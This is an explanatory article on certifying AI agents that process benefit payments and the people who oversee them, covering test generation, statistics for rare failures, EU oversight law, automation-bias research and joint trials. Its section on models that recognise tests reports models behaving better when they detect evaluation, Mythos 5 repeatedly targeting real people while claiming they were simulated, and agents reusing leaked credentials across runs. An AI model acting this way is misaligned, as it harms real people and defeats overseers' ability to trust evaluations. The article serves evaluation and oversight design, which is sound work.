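Writing thousands of test cases by hand is slow, and their writers tend to forget rules they seldom use. Tuan and Sanyal propose generating the cases from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. For each rule, a language model writes at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should detect a violation. If the rule contains a number, such as a savings limit for a benefit, the model adds cases just above and below that number. Other cases test the agent's calculations and its response to attempts at manipulation.

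A second language model judges the agent's answers. If the pass rate is 95 per cent or more, the agent is approved for deployment. Between 80 and 95 per cent, a senior person has to review it, and below 80 per cent the software that controls deployment blocks it. Agents with more autonomy would face more test cases and a higher pass mark.

A single pass rate is risky. An agent could fail 50 of 1,000 test cases and still win approval, even if all 50 failures were payments to a thief. A separate limit for serious failures would make the scheme safer.

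Tuan and Sanyal's experiments covered only the writing of test cases. They compared four ways of prompting a model to write cases for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and for banking and insurance in Vietnam, producing 60 sets of 30 cases. Cases from ontology-based prompts covered 48.3 per cent of a checklist of 125 legal requirements, compared with 33.1 per cent for a common method that combines invented users with types of situation. Cases from a plain prompt that named only the agent's role and industry covered about 41 per cent, and those from a prompt with excerpts from the same ontology covered about 45 per cent. The ontology-based prompts' lead over these last two was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

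More importantly, the ontology's cases were no better than the others at finding faults. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 errors in agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold. When run, the ontology's cases caught 40 per cent of them, the lowest figure of the four, although this pattern did not recur when other models wrote the cases. A certifier wants test cases mainly to find faults, so the result is a serious weakness.

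The proposed certificate also requires the cases to cover 95 per cent of the applicable rules, roughly twice what the best method achieved. No agent in the pilot reached the 95 per cent pass mark either. Tuan and Sanyal call the thresholds illustrative and have not compared them with real incident rates. The judge was the same Claude model that wrote the cases in the main experiment. Tuan also founded the company behind the platform, though the paper reports the unfavourable results in full. Simulated cases look useful as an easy addition to human-written ones, but this evidence does not support relying on them alone.

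### How many runs are enough

For serious unauthorised actions, the certifier might want to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure would be 0.999 to the power of *n*. The certifier needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which takes 2,995 runs. If it is willing to accept one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one, and the number rises to about 4,740:

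(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, where *p* is 0.001

The shorter test is cheaper but fails many good agents:

| True rate of serious unauthorised actions | Chance of passing with 2,995 runs and no failures | Chance of passing with about 4,740 runs and at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |

A developer with a very safe agent should prefer the longer test, even if it has to pay for the extra runs. The certifier must choose which test to use before testing starts. If it plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,740, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

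An agent that passes either test could still take two serious unauthorised actions a day, because the tests allow a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the agent handles 2,000 claims a day. To show that it takes fewer than one such action in a month of 20 working days, the certifier would need about 120,000 clean runs. At an invented price of 50 cents a run, that would raise the cost of testing from about 1,500 dollars to 60,000. Removing a permission that the agent doesn't need would often be cheaper, because software that blocks an action altogether needs far fewer tests.

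### Repeated runs that are not independent

The calculation assumes that each run gives the certifier new information. Suppose the certifier writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times. If the agent always treats the same scenario in the same way, the 3,000 runs amount to only 30 tests, and 30 tests without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

Most agents vary somewhat between runs of the same scenario, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to between 30 and 3,000 independent tests. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 runs per scenario and a *ρ* of 0.5, 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent tests. If none of the runs produces a serious failure, the failure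 rate is probably below 5 per cent, which could still mean up to 100 serious failures a day at the benefits agency.

Adding scenarios helps much more than repeating the same ones. Trials on 3,000 different claims would be closer to independent, although claims from one month or one town may still share features that suit the agent. Repetition is the right way to measure consistency, so the plan needs both, and the report should give the number of scenarios and the number of repetitions.

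Runs can also influence one another directly. Business Standard reports that in AISI's July tests, an agent left account credentials online, and agents in later runs found and reused them. A certifier can prevent this by resetting the whole environment after each run and cutting off any outside service where an agent could leave something behind.

### Models that recognise the test

Running more tests will not help if the agent behaves better in tests than in deployment. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). thezvi notes that OpenAI also reported more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

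Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness with tools that read the model's internal states. A judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a model that becomes more careful when it recognises a test makes every other result look too good, while merely mentioning the test is no problem for a certifier.

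A certifier can measure how signs of a test affect an agent's behaviour by changing only those signs. It could give the agent 1,000 claims with round sums and implausible addresses, then the same claims with realistic details, and compare the error rates. Tool responses must also be realistic, since inconsistencies can reveal the test. If the agent makes more errors on the realistic version, the certifier should use that error rate and suspect that the true rate is even higher.

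Shadow mode is harder for the agent to recognise as a test, because the claims are real and contain no invented details. The agent might still realise that its payments have no effect. Shadow tests also give the agent only ordinary work, in which forged letters are rare.

### Two readings of one replay

AISI and Anthropic both re-examined the July incident and published their analyses on 23 October. Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the transcript to see what different models would do next. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays and three other models in 0 to 13 per cent. The rate for Mythos 5 is much higher than the nine in 43 runs of the original test because the replays began when the agent was already in trouble. It measures how Mythos 5 behaves in that situation and gives little evidence of how often an agent gets into it.

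The three other models were newer, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about why they did better. According to Brinsa, Anthropic doubts that awareness of the test explains the difference. In AISI's evaluations, the newer models mentioned being tested far more often, so AISI considers it unclear whether they are better behaved or just more aware of being tested.

The rates cannot settle this. Suppose a newer model recognises 80 per cent of replays as tests and behaves well in those, but attacks in half of the others. Its measured rate is 10 per cent, within the range Anthropic found, yet it would attack about half the time if the same situation arose in real work. A model that attacks 10 per cent of the time, whether or not it thinks it is being tested, would get the same result.

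An agent's supposed awareness of a test can also accompany an attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. AISI also edited the summary of events it gave the model to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

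This makes it hard to excuse the behaviour as a harmless misunderstanding. Anthropic had reached a similar view of an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

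They also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a certifier cannot replace these tests with an interview. Even if developer B's agent correctly answers that it must never look up a person without an open claim, the certifier still has to watch what it does when a tax record is missing.

AISI's caution is the better policy for a certificate because the tax authority would bear the consequences if Anthropic were wrong about its newer models, though Anthropic may well be right. Until the certifier can show that an agent behaves the same way with and without signs of a test, it should grant the lower tier and continue to require a person to approve the payments that would do the most harm.

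## Qualifying a human overseer

If developer B's certificate requires a person to approve some payments, the benefits agency needs evidence that its overseer can tell a wrong payment from a right one, because the agent may recommend both with equal confidence. An experienced caseworker is an obvious candidate because they know the benefit rules, but they may have had little practice at catching somebody else's mistakes, which is different from preparing decisions.

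### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits as high-risk, so a European benefits agency would have a legal duty to oversee these agents. Developers must build a system that people can oversee, and the agency, as the deployer, must find people who are able to do it.

*Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of that part of the Act, sets out what developers must enable an overseer to do. Overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Stopping in a safe state takes some planning, because if the overseer stops developer B's agent halfway through a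 batch, somebody has to know which claimants it has already paid, or a restart could pay them twice.

The agency has a shorter duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention an exam or a certificate, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The agency could appoint a good caseworker after one afternoon of training and argue that this was enough. This flexibility probably suits a law that covers everything from benefits to border control, but it means the tax authority learns little from hearing that the agency complies. Practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warn that oversight is not a complete safeguard, because it depends on whether the overseer knows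 enough to question a decision.

The Act has stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their errors were unrelated, both would confirm only one in 100. Their errors may well be related, though, because both see the same blurred photograph and know the system flagged a match. The check also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The check might matter most in those fields, because a false match can lead to somebody being detained.

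In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), softened a broader duty in Article 4, which covers all staff who work with AI. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support their staff's literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the regulation's preamble, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that Article 4 does not require outside certification or an AI officer. It still recommends keeping training records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

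The Omnibus did not relax the requirements for overseers, since it did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. A course on what language models are might satisfy Article 4, but it would not show that the overseer can spot a payslip that belongs to somebody else.

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that started its agents in early 2027 could therefore run them for about three and a half years before the Act required a competent overseer. An agent whose developer keeps replacing the model would probably lose the exemption sooner.

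### Draft standards and American guidance

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. The overseer who approves 200 flagged claims a day intervenes after an alert, while a colleague who samples last month's payments reviews them afterwards. The two jobs need different exams, because the colleague has time to look for patterns but can no longer stop the payments.

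The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, which would go further than the awareness that Article 14 requires. Its table of contents lists competency requirements only for reviewers of remote biometric identification, and lists training material for other overseers. If the final text keeps this structure, it will help a benefits agency train its overseer but not decide whether the overseer is good enough. According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October 2026, so the text may change.

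An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, reached the same stage earlier, with comments due by 16 February 2026. Its title, as given in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), suggests that it will offer recommendations, but a certifier needs requirements that a candidate can pass or fail. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written a paragraph-by-paragraph guideline to Article 14. It predates the Omnibus but should still be useful, because Article 14 has not changed.

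Under item MAP 3.4 of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organisations should define, assess and document their processes for making operators proficient with an AI system's performance and trustworthiness. The item also covers relevant technical standards and certifications, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4*. NIST is revising the framework, according to NIST's *Map*.

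NIST's companion document on generative AI is more specific. Its suggestions, listed in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3*, include certification programmes that test how well people can manage the risks, and keeping tests of people separate from tests of the AI. Separating the tests is good advice because, if the agent and its overseer together get 98 per cent of claims right, the agent may be excellent and the overseer may be approving everything unread.

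### From the job to the pass mark

None of these documents gives an agency an exam it could use on Monday. To write one, a certifier should begin with a job analysis, in which somebody watches overseers at work and records what they do, how often, and what happens when they do it badly. ISO/IEC 17024 expects a certification scheme for people to rest on an analysis of this kind. For the benefits overseer, part of the result might look like this:

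| Task | What the overseer needs | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Check a flagged claim against the original records | The habit of comparing names, dates and amounts | Cases with seeded errors |
| Refuse a payment and explain why | Knowledge of the rules, and clear writing | A written decision that two examiners mark separately |
| Ask for missing evidence | An understanding of what the records cannot show | A claim where both agents relied on the same old payslip |
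| Stop the agents | Recognition that one error may be part of a pattern | A simulated incident, against the clock |

The analysis should record how often the overseer performs each task and how much harm a mistake could cause. The overseer may check 40,000 claims in a year and stop the agents once, so an exam weighted by working time would hardly test the decision to stop them. Yet if the overseer makes that decision too slowly, a shared fault could reach hundreds of claimants.

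Written questions are a cheap and fair way to test whether a candidate knows a savings limit, but they poorly test whether the candidate would notice, on page seven of a bank statement, that a claimant's savings exceed it. With a question like "Are these savings over the limit?", the candidate already knows what to check. Practical cases should therefore include plenty of irrelevant documents, and candidates should not be told which page to read.

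The certifier needs a pass mark that it could explain to someone who failed. A common way to set one for written exams is the Angoff method. Several experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this person answers each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of their average estimates. Suppose an exam has 40 questions, and the experts' average estimates are 0.9 for 10 of them, 0.75 for 20 and 0.5 for the other 10. The pass mark is then 9 + 15 + 5, or 29. A pass mark of 80 per cent would be 32, and would fail some people whom the experts consider competent. On an easier exam, 80 per cent could pass people whom the experts don't consider competent.

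Experts often disagree a lot about this imaginary candidate, so a certifier should show them some real results and let them revise their estimates. A more direct method for the practical exam starts from the harm the agency is willing to accept. If the agents flag 16 wrong decisions a day and the agency can tolerate two of them getting past the overseer, the overseer has to catch at least 14, or 87.5 per cent. The tolerance is a policy choice, so the agency should make it openly before anyone sits the exam.

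After a year the certifier can compare overseers' exam scores with their performance at work. If those who scored 95 per cent catch no more errors than those who barely passed, the exam is measuring something other than the ability to do the job, perhaps how well people read exam questions.

Overseers also need to requalify whenever the agent changes substantially. An overseer who has learned that developer A's agent confuses weekly and monthly pay may still be looking for that mistake after an update has replaced it with a different one. A short retest on errors from the new version would catch this much sooner than a full exam every three years.

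### A multiple-choice certificate and two older licences

Certiprof's AI Agent Manager exam has 40 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent, or 32 correct answers. If each question has four options, a candidate who knows 28 answers and guesses the other 12 has about a 35 per cent chance of passing, and one who knows 30 has about a 76 per cent chance. Those odds are tolerable for a test of knowledge, but the exam does not require candidates to catch an agent's mistake or stop an agent.

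American nuclear reactor operators also need 80 per cent on a written exam, but their licence is more demanding in other ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the exam questions to draw on a systematic analysis of operators' duties. Candidates also take an operating test, partly in a simulator of their plant's control room, where examiners watch them respond to faults. European air traffic controllers hold a licence with a rating for a type of control, such as approach control, and an endorsement for the unit where they work.

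| Requirement | US reactor operator | European air traffic controller | A possible rule for the benefits overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is valid | One named facility | One unit and the positions named there | One deployment and named versions of both agents |
| Practical test | Simulator and plant walk-through | Assessment at the working position | Claims in a copy of the payment system |
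| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | No break longer than 90 days at most | A minimum number of reviewed claims each month |
| Retesting | Operating test every year, written exam in a cycle of up to two years | Endorsement lasts up to three years | A yearly practical test, and a short one after major updates |

The requirement for recent practice is the one most worth copying. A reactor operator who has not worked enough shifts in a quarter must spend at least 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before returning to normal duty. Similarly, a manager who earned a certificate in benefits oversight in 2026 and never used it should not be allowed to approve payments with it in 2029.

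Copying every requirement for reactor operators would be excessive. Their training usually takes more than a year, and a benefits agency that demanded as much might have nobody to stop its agents in the meantime. The harm also differs, since a single misjudged claim cannot damage a city, though a fault repeated across thousands of claims could seriously harm many families. Practice is easier to arrange for a benefits overseer. A replica control room is expensive to build, but the certifier already has a working copy of the agent and a payment system that moves no money, so candidates can practise on the software they will oversee, including last week's version.

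### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with automated advice. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as the benefits overseer would do by approving a payment that developer B's agent wrongly recommends. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the agent might flag a claim only for a missing signature, and the overseer might find the signature but not notice that the wage is also wrong.

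In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid. The aid was usually right but missed some events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

Experts are more accurate than less experienced people when an AI is wrong, but they still make many mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The benefits agency therefore has a reason to prefer an experienced caseworker, but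 it should not assume that one will overrule a bad recommendation.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken 20 hours of AI literacy training. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who got sound advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

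This result suggests that an AI literacy course may not be enough to qualify someone as an overseer. The course may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have done even worse, but the experiment didn't include any.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing what the machine missed). Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make either kind of error. This is some evidence against relying on a second person, but it does not settle the case of the EU's two-person check. Those reviewers have to confirm a match separately, whereas crew members work together and may each leave the checking to the other.

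*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. All of them learned that the aid could fail, but only some experienced its failures during training. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the information behind the aid's advice. The paper concludes that such training reduces complacency but may not eliminate it.

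This is modest support for the plausible idea that people check a machine more carefully after it has failed them than after being warned that it might, because the evidence comes from only 24 people using an aid much simpler than a language model. None of these experiments compares trained and untrained overseers of current AI agents, so it is unknown how much such training would help a benefits overseer. An overseer who has just seen an agent fail ten times in training may also start to refuse sound payments, and only an exam that counts needless refusals would detect this.

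Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether it is enough for the law to make people aware of automation bias, since design and working conditions also cause it. The experiment in Pakistan supports their view. An agency can change the design at little cost, for instance by hiding the agent's recommendation until the overseer has recorded a first opinion. Each case then takes longer, but the overseer can compare the recommendation with that opinion.

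### An exam with 40 seeded errors

The certifier can now set the practical exam. The candidate reviews 100 claims, each with the agent's recommendation to pay and its reasons. The candidate has 2.4 minutes per claim, the same as the overseer has at work, so the exam takes four hours. The certifier has seeded an error in 40 of the recommendations, and the other 60 are sound. The candidate catches 36 of the errors and wrongly rejects six sound claims.

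The detection rate is 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent. Because 40 errors is a small sample, the candidate's true rate could plausibly be from about 76 to 97 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The false-alarm rate is 6 out of 60, or 10 per cent, with an interval of about 4 to 21 per cent.

An examiner needs both rates, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting every claim. Signal detection theory combines them in a sensitivity index, *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well somebody tells wrong claims from sound ones, however willing they are to reject:

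*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For this candidate, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so *d*′ is about 2.6. A candidate who guessed would score 0. The calculation assumes that the degree to which claims look suspicious varies as much among sound claims as among wrong ones, and that the candidate rejects any claim above some threshold of suspicion.

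Two invented rivals show why the certifier should not rely on one figure:

| Candidate | Errors caught, of 40 | Sound claims rejected, of 60 | Correct decisions, of 100 | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate above | 36 | 6 | 90 | 2.6 |
| A suspicious candidate | 39 | 48 | 51 | 1.1 |
| A trusting candidate | 24 | 1 | 83 | 2.4 |

The suspicious candidate has the best detection rate but would hold up most of the sound payments. The trusting one has a fairly good *d*′ but would let through four in every ten wrong payments. A sensible pass rule therefore sets both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. Assessors can then use *d*′ to decide what training a failed candidate needs. The trusting candidate can already recognise most errors and needs to refuse more readily, while the suspicious candidate needs to learn to tell wrong payments from sound ones.

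A single exam is still an imprecise test. If the pass mark is 36 errors caught, someone who catches 90 per cent in the long run has only a 63 per cent chance of passing, and someone who catches 80 per cent has an 8 per cent chance. The certifier could raise the pass mark to 38, so that the interval for anyone who passes lies wholly above 80 per cent, but then the 90 per cent overseer would pass only about one time in five. Using more cases over several days is fairer and also shows how the candidate performs on a bad day.

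The 40 errors should cover the kinds that the job analysis found, in known proportions. Suppose ten involve someone else's documents, and the candidate misses four of these but none of the others. The candidate still catches 90 per cent of the errors overall, but only 60 per cent of that kind, and a fraudster who discovered the weakness could use that kind every time.

Some errors can't be tested in the usual form because the file doesn't reveal them. If a pay cut was never reported, for example, nothing in the file is inconsistent, and the right response is to ask the employer. Candidates therefore need the option to request more information, as well as to approve or reject. Without it, those who recognise that the file isn't enough to decide the case will lose marks.

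The certifier could measure how much the agent's advice influences a candidate by dividing the errors into two sets of equal difficulty and showing the agent's recommendation with only one set. A candidate who catches 18 of 20 errors without the advice and 13 of 20 with it knows the rules but defers to the agent, so more lessons on the rules would not help much.

### When errors are uncommon

In the exam, four in ten of the decisions on claims were wrong, but the overseer will see a far smaller proportion at work. If the agents flag 200 claims and these include 16 of the day's 20 wrong decisions, 8 per cent of the decisions the overseer sees will be wrong. If the flags are no better than chance, only 1 per cent will be. Research on rare targets suggests that the same person may catch a smaller share of the wrong decisions when they are this much rarer than in the exam.

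In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in 100 did.

The effect also occurs in clinical work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The overseer's exam is much like that session, which would have made these radiologists look considerably better than they were in the clinic.

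In a later series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) traced the effect mainly to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. People could still distinguish targets from other items about as well as before, but they had become less willing to report one. This fits an earlier study in which Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images from 28 to 2 per cent and found no significant change in a measure of accuracy that does not depend on the threshold. People may also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything.

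The benefits overseer would have good reasons to change the threshold for rejecting a claim. In the exam, 36 of the candidate's 42 rejections were right. With the same error rates at work, the overseer would catch about 14 of the day's 16 flagged errors but also reject about 18 of the 184 sound claims, so more than half the rejections would be mistaken. Each mistaken rejection delays somebody's money and brings a complaint. After a few weeks, the overseer would probably begin to accept the agent's decision when unsure.

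Suppose the overseer becomes cautious enough to reject only 2 per cent of sound claims, with *d*′ unchanged at 2.56. Since *z*(0.02) is −2.05, the *z* value for detection falls to 0.51, a detection rate of about 69 per cent. The overseer now catches 11 of the 16 errors a day and misses five, compared with the between one and two misses predicted from the exam, but about 15 more claimants a day get their money on time. That may even be the better trade-off, but the agency ought to choose it deliberately.

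Most of this research concerns images, whereas checking a claim partly involves following steps. If the payment system makes the overseer type in the date of the latest payslip before approving, the overseer can't skip that check, however rare old payslips are. The effect may be larger for errors that no step covers, such as a letter that doesn't sound like the claimant.

An exam with a realistic share of errors is one answer, but it takes a long time. If 8 per cent of claims are wrong, including 40 errors requires 500 claims and 20 hours. At 1 per cent, it requires 4,000 claims and 20 full working days. It would take less extra time to copy the breast-screening study and add two seeded errors a day to the overseer's ordinary work. This would provide 40 seeded errors in 20 working days and raise the share of wrong claims only from 8 to about 9 per cent. Airports already do something similar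 with software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners at once whether they caught them.

The payment system must block the claims that the agency has seeded with errors, even if the overseer approves them. The overseer should know that the agency seeds errors, but not which claims contain them. The agency could make the exam result provisional until the month of hidden cases is complete.

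Seeded errors may also help the overseer stay alert. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice in which targets were common, with immediate feedback, helped people keep a good threshold when targets became rare again. An overseer could begin the day with ten practice claims, half of them wrong, and see the answers straight away. This would take 24 minutes, the same time as checking ten real claims. Nobody appears to have tested whether it works for people who check an AI agent's payments.

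## Testing the agent and the overseer together

Developer B's agent has passed its tests, and the overseer caught 36 of the 40 errors seeded in the practical exam. The benefits agency could hold both certificates and still let more than a third of its wrong payments through.

One reason to test the agent and the overseer together is that the certifier wrote the errors in the overseer's exam, whereas at work the overseer has to catch the errors these agents make. If the agents are good enough to avoid easy errors, such as a wrong name, the overseer will see only hard ones and will probably catch a smaller share of them than in the exam.

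The overseer may also have too little time, for instance because this agent writes long explanations or its documents open slowly. The stop control may work too late. If developer B's system sends the morning's payments to the bank in one batch at noon, an overseer who presses stop at 12:05 can't hold back any of them.

### Pairs compared with the better member

A person and an AI together often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, pairs trailed the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 standard deviations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, mostly covered older kinds of AI and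 found a gap of 0.23.

In the 2024 review, human-AI pairs beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

The benefits agency could easily have this problem. Suppose the agents flag 14 wrong decisions and 186 sound ones, and the overseer catches 13 of the 14 but also rejects a tenth of the sound ones, or about 19. The day's wrong outcomes then rise from 20 to 26, because the overseer stops 13 wrong payments but delays 19 good ones. The agency may still want the overseer, since a delayed payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. If one wrong payment does as much harm as three delays, the agents alone cause 60 units of harm a day, and the agents and overseer together cause 40. A joint test therefore needs a baseline in which the agents work alone, and the agency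 has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular pair, because results varied widely between experiments. The 2026 review also relied on AI agents to search for papers and extract data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the earlier review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. The earlier review also found losses mainly in decision tasks, which include checking claims, and gains in creating content. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which agents did better with a person involved than on their own.

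### Errors that look fine

An experiment with a coding agent comes closer to the overseer's job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A certifier should therefore give no weight to an overseer's own opinion of how well the checking went.

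The success rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, which is a good reason to test overseers on the errors their own agents make. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, but this doesn't prove that a minimum time per claim would help, because fixing a defect itself takes time.

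Each participant worked with one agent, whereas the benefits overseer has two. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the user of even one agent has several jobs, including granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing consequences, while keeping track of a large and varied stream of information. More agents would presumably make this harder, but experiments that measure how much harder seem to be lacking. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, most work on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. A certifier therefore can't look up a safe number of agents per person and has to test the specific arrangement it is certifying.

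### Checklists or empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether an organisation meets the EU's oversight rules. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while somebody measures whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and overrule the decisions they should.

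The benefits agency could complete the checklist in an afternoon, but it could tick all three items and still have a stop button that works only after the noon batch has gone out. An empirical test could reveal this, but it needs people who know how to run experiments, and its results may not apply to another agency. It is unclear how often to repeat the test, since software updates and staff changes could make its results outdated.

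Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an empirical test, for example by running the test when the checklist gives no clear answer. This would save money, but an agency with perfect paperwork would escape the test even if its overseer caught nothing. It would be safer to base the decision to test on the possible harm. A checklist may be enough for an agent that drafts letters, but an agent that makes payments should have a trial. The checklist is still worth doing first, because a two-week trial is pointless if the overseer has no authority to stop developer B's agent.

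They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies it afterwards. Before the trial begins, the certifier should therefore write down what would make the pair fail. Their position paper has no data, so it doesn't show how well a trial predicts months of ordinary work.

### A joint trial over ten shifts

A trial for the benefits agency could last ten full shifts. The certifier runs the exact versions of both agents in a copy of the payment system, with the same batch times. The overseer works as usual, with the same screens, breaks and phone calls. Each day the agents process 2,000 past claims with known outcomes and get about one in 100 wrong, the same error rate as in real use.

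Ten shifts produce about 200 wrong decisions. If the agents and the overseer together stop 126 of them, or 63 per cent, the true rate is probably between 56 and 69 per cent. After a single shift in which they stopped 13 of 20, the true rate could be from 43 to 82 per cent. Caseworkers made the original decisions, so the known outcomes will contain some mistakes. Two other caseworkers should review any claim where the agents disagree with the record.

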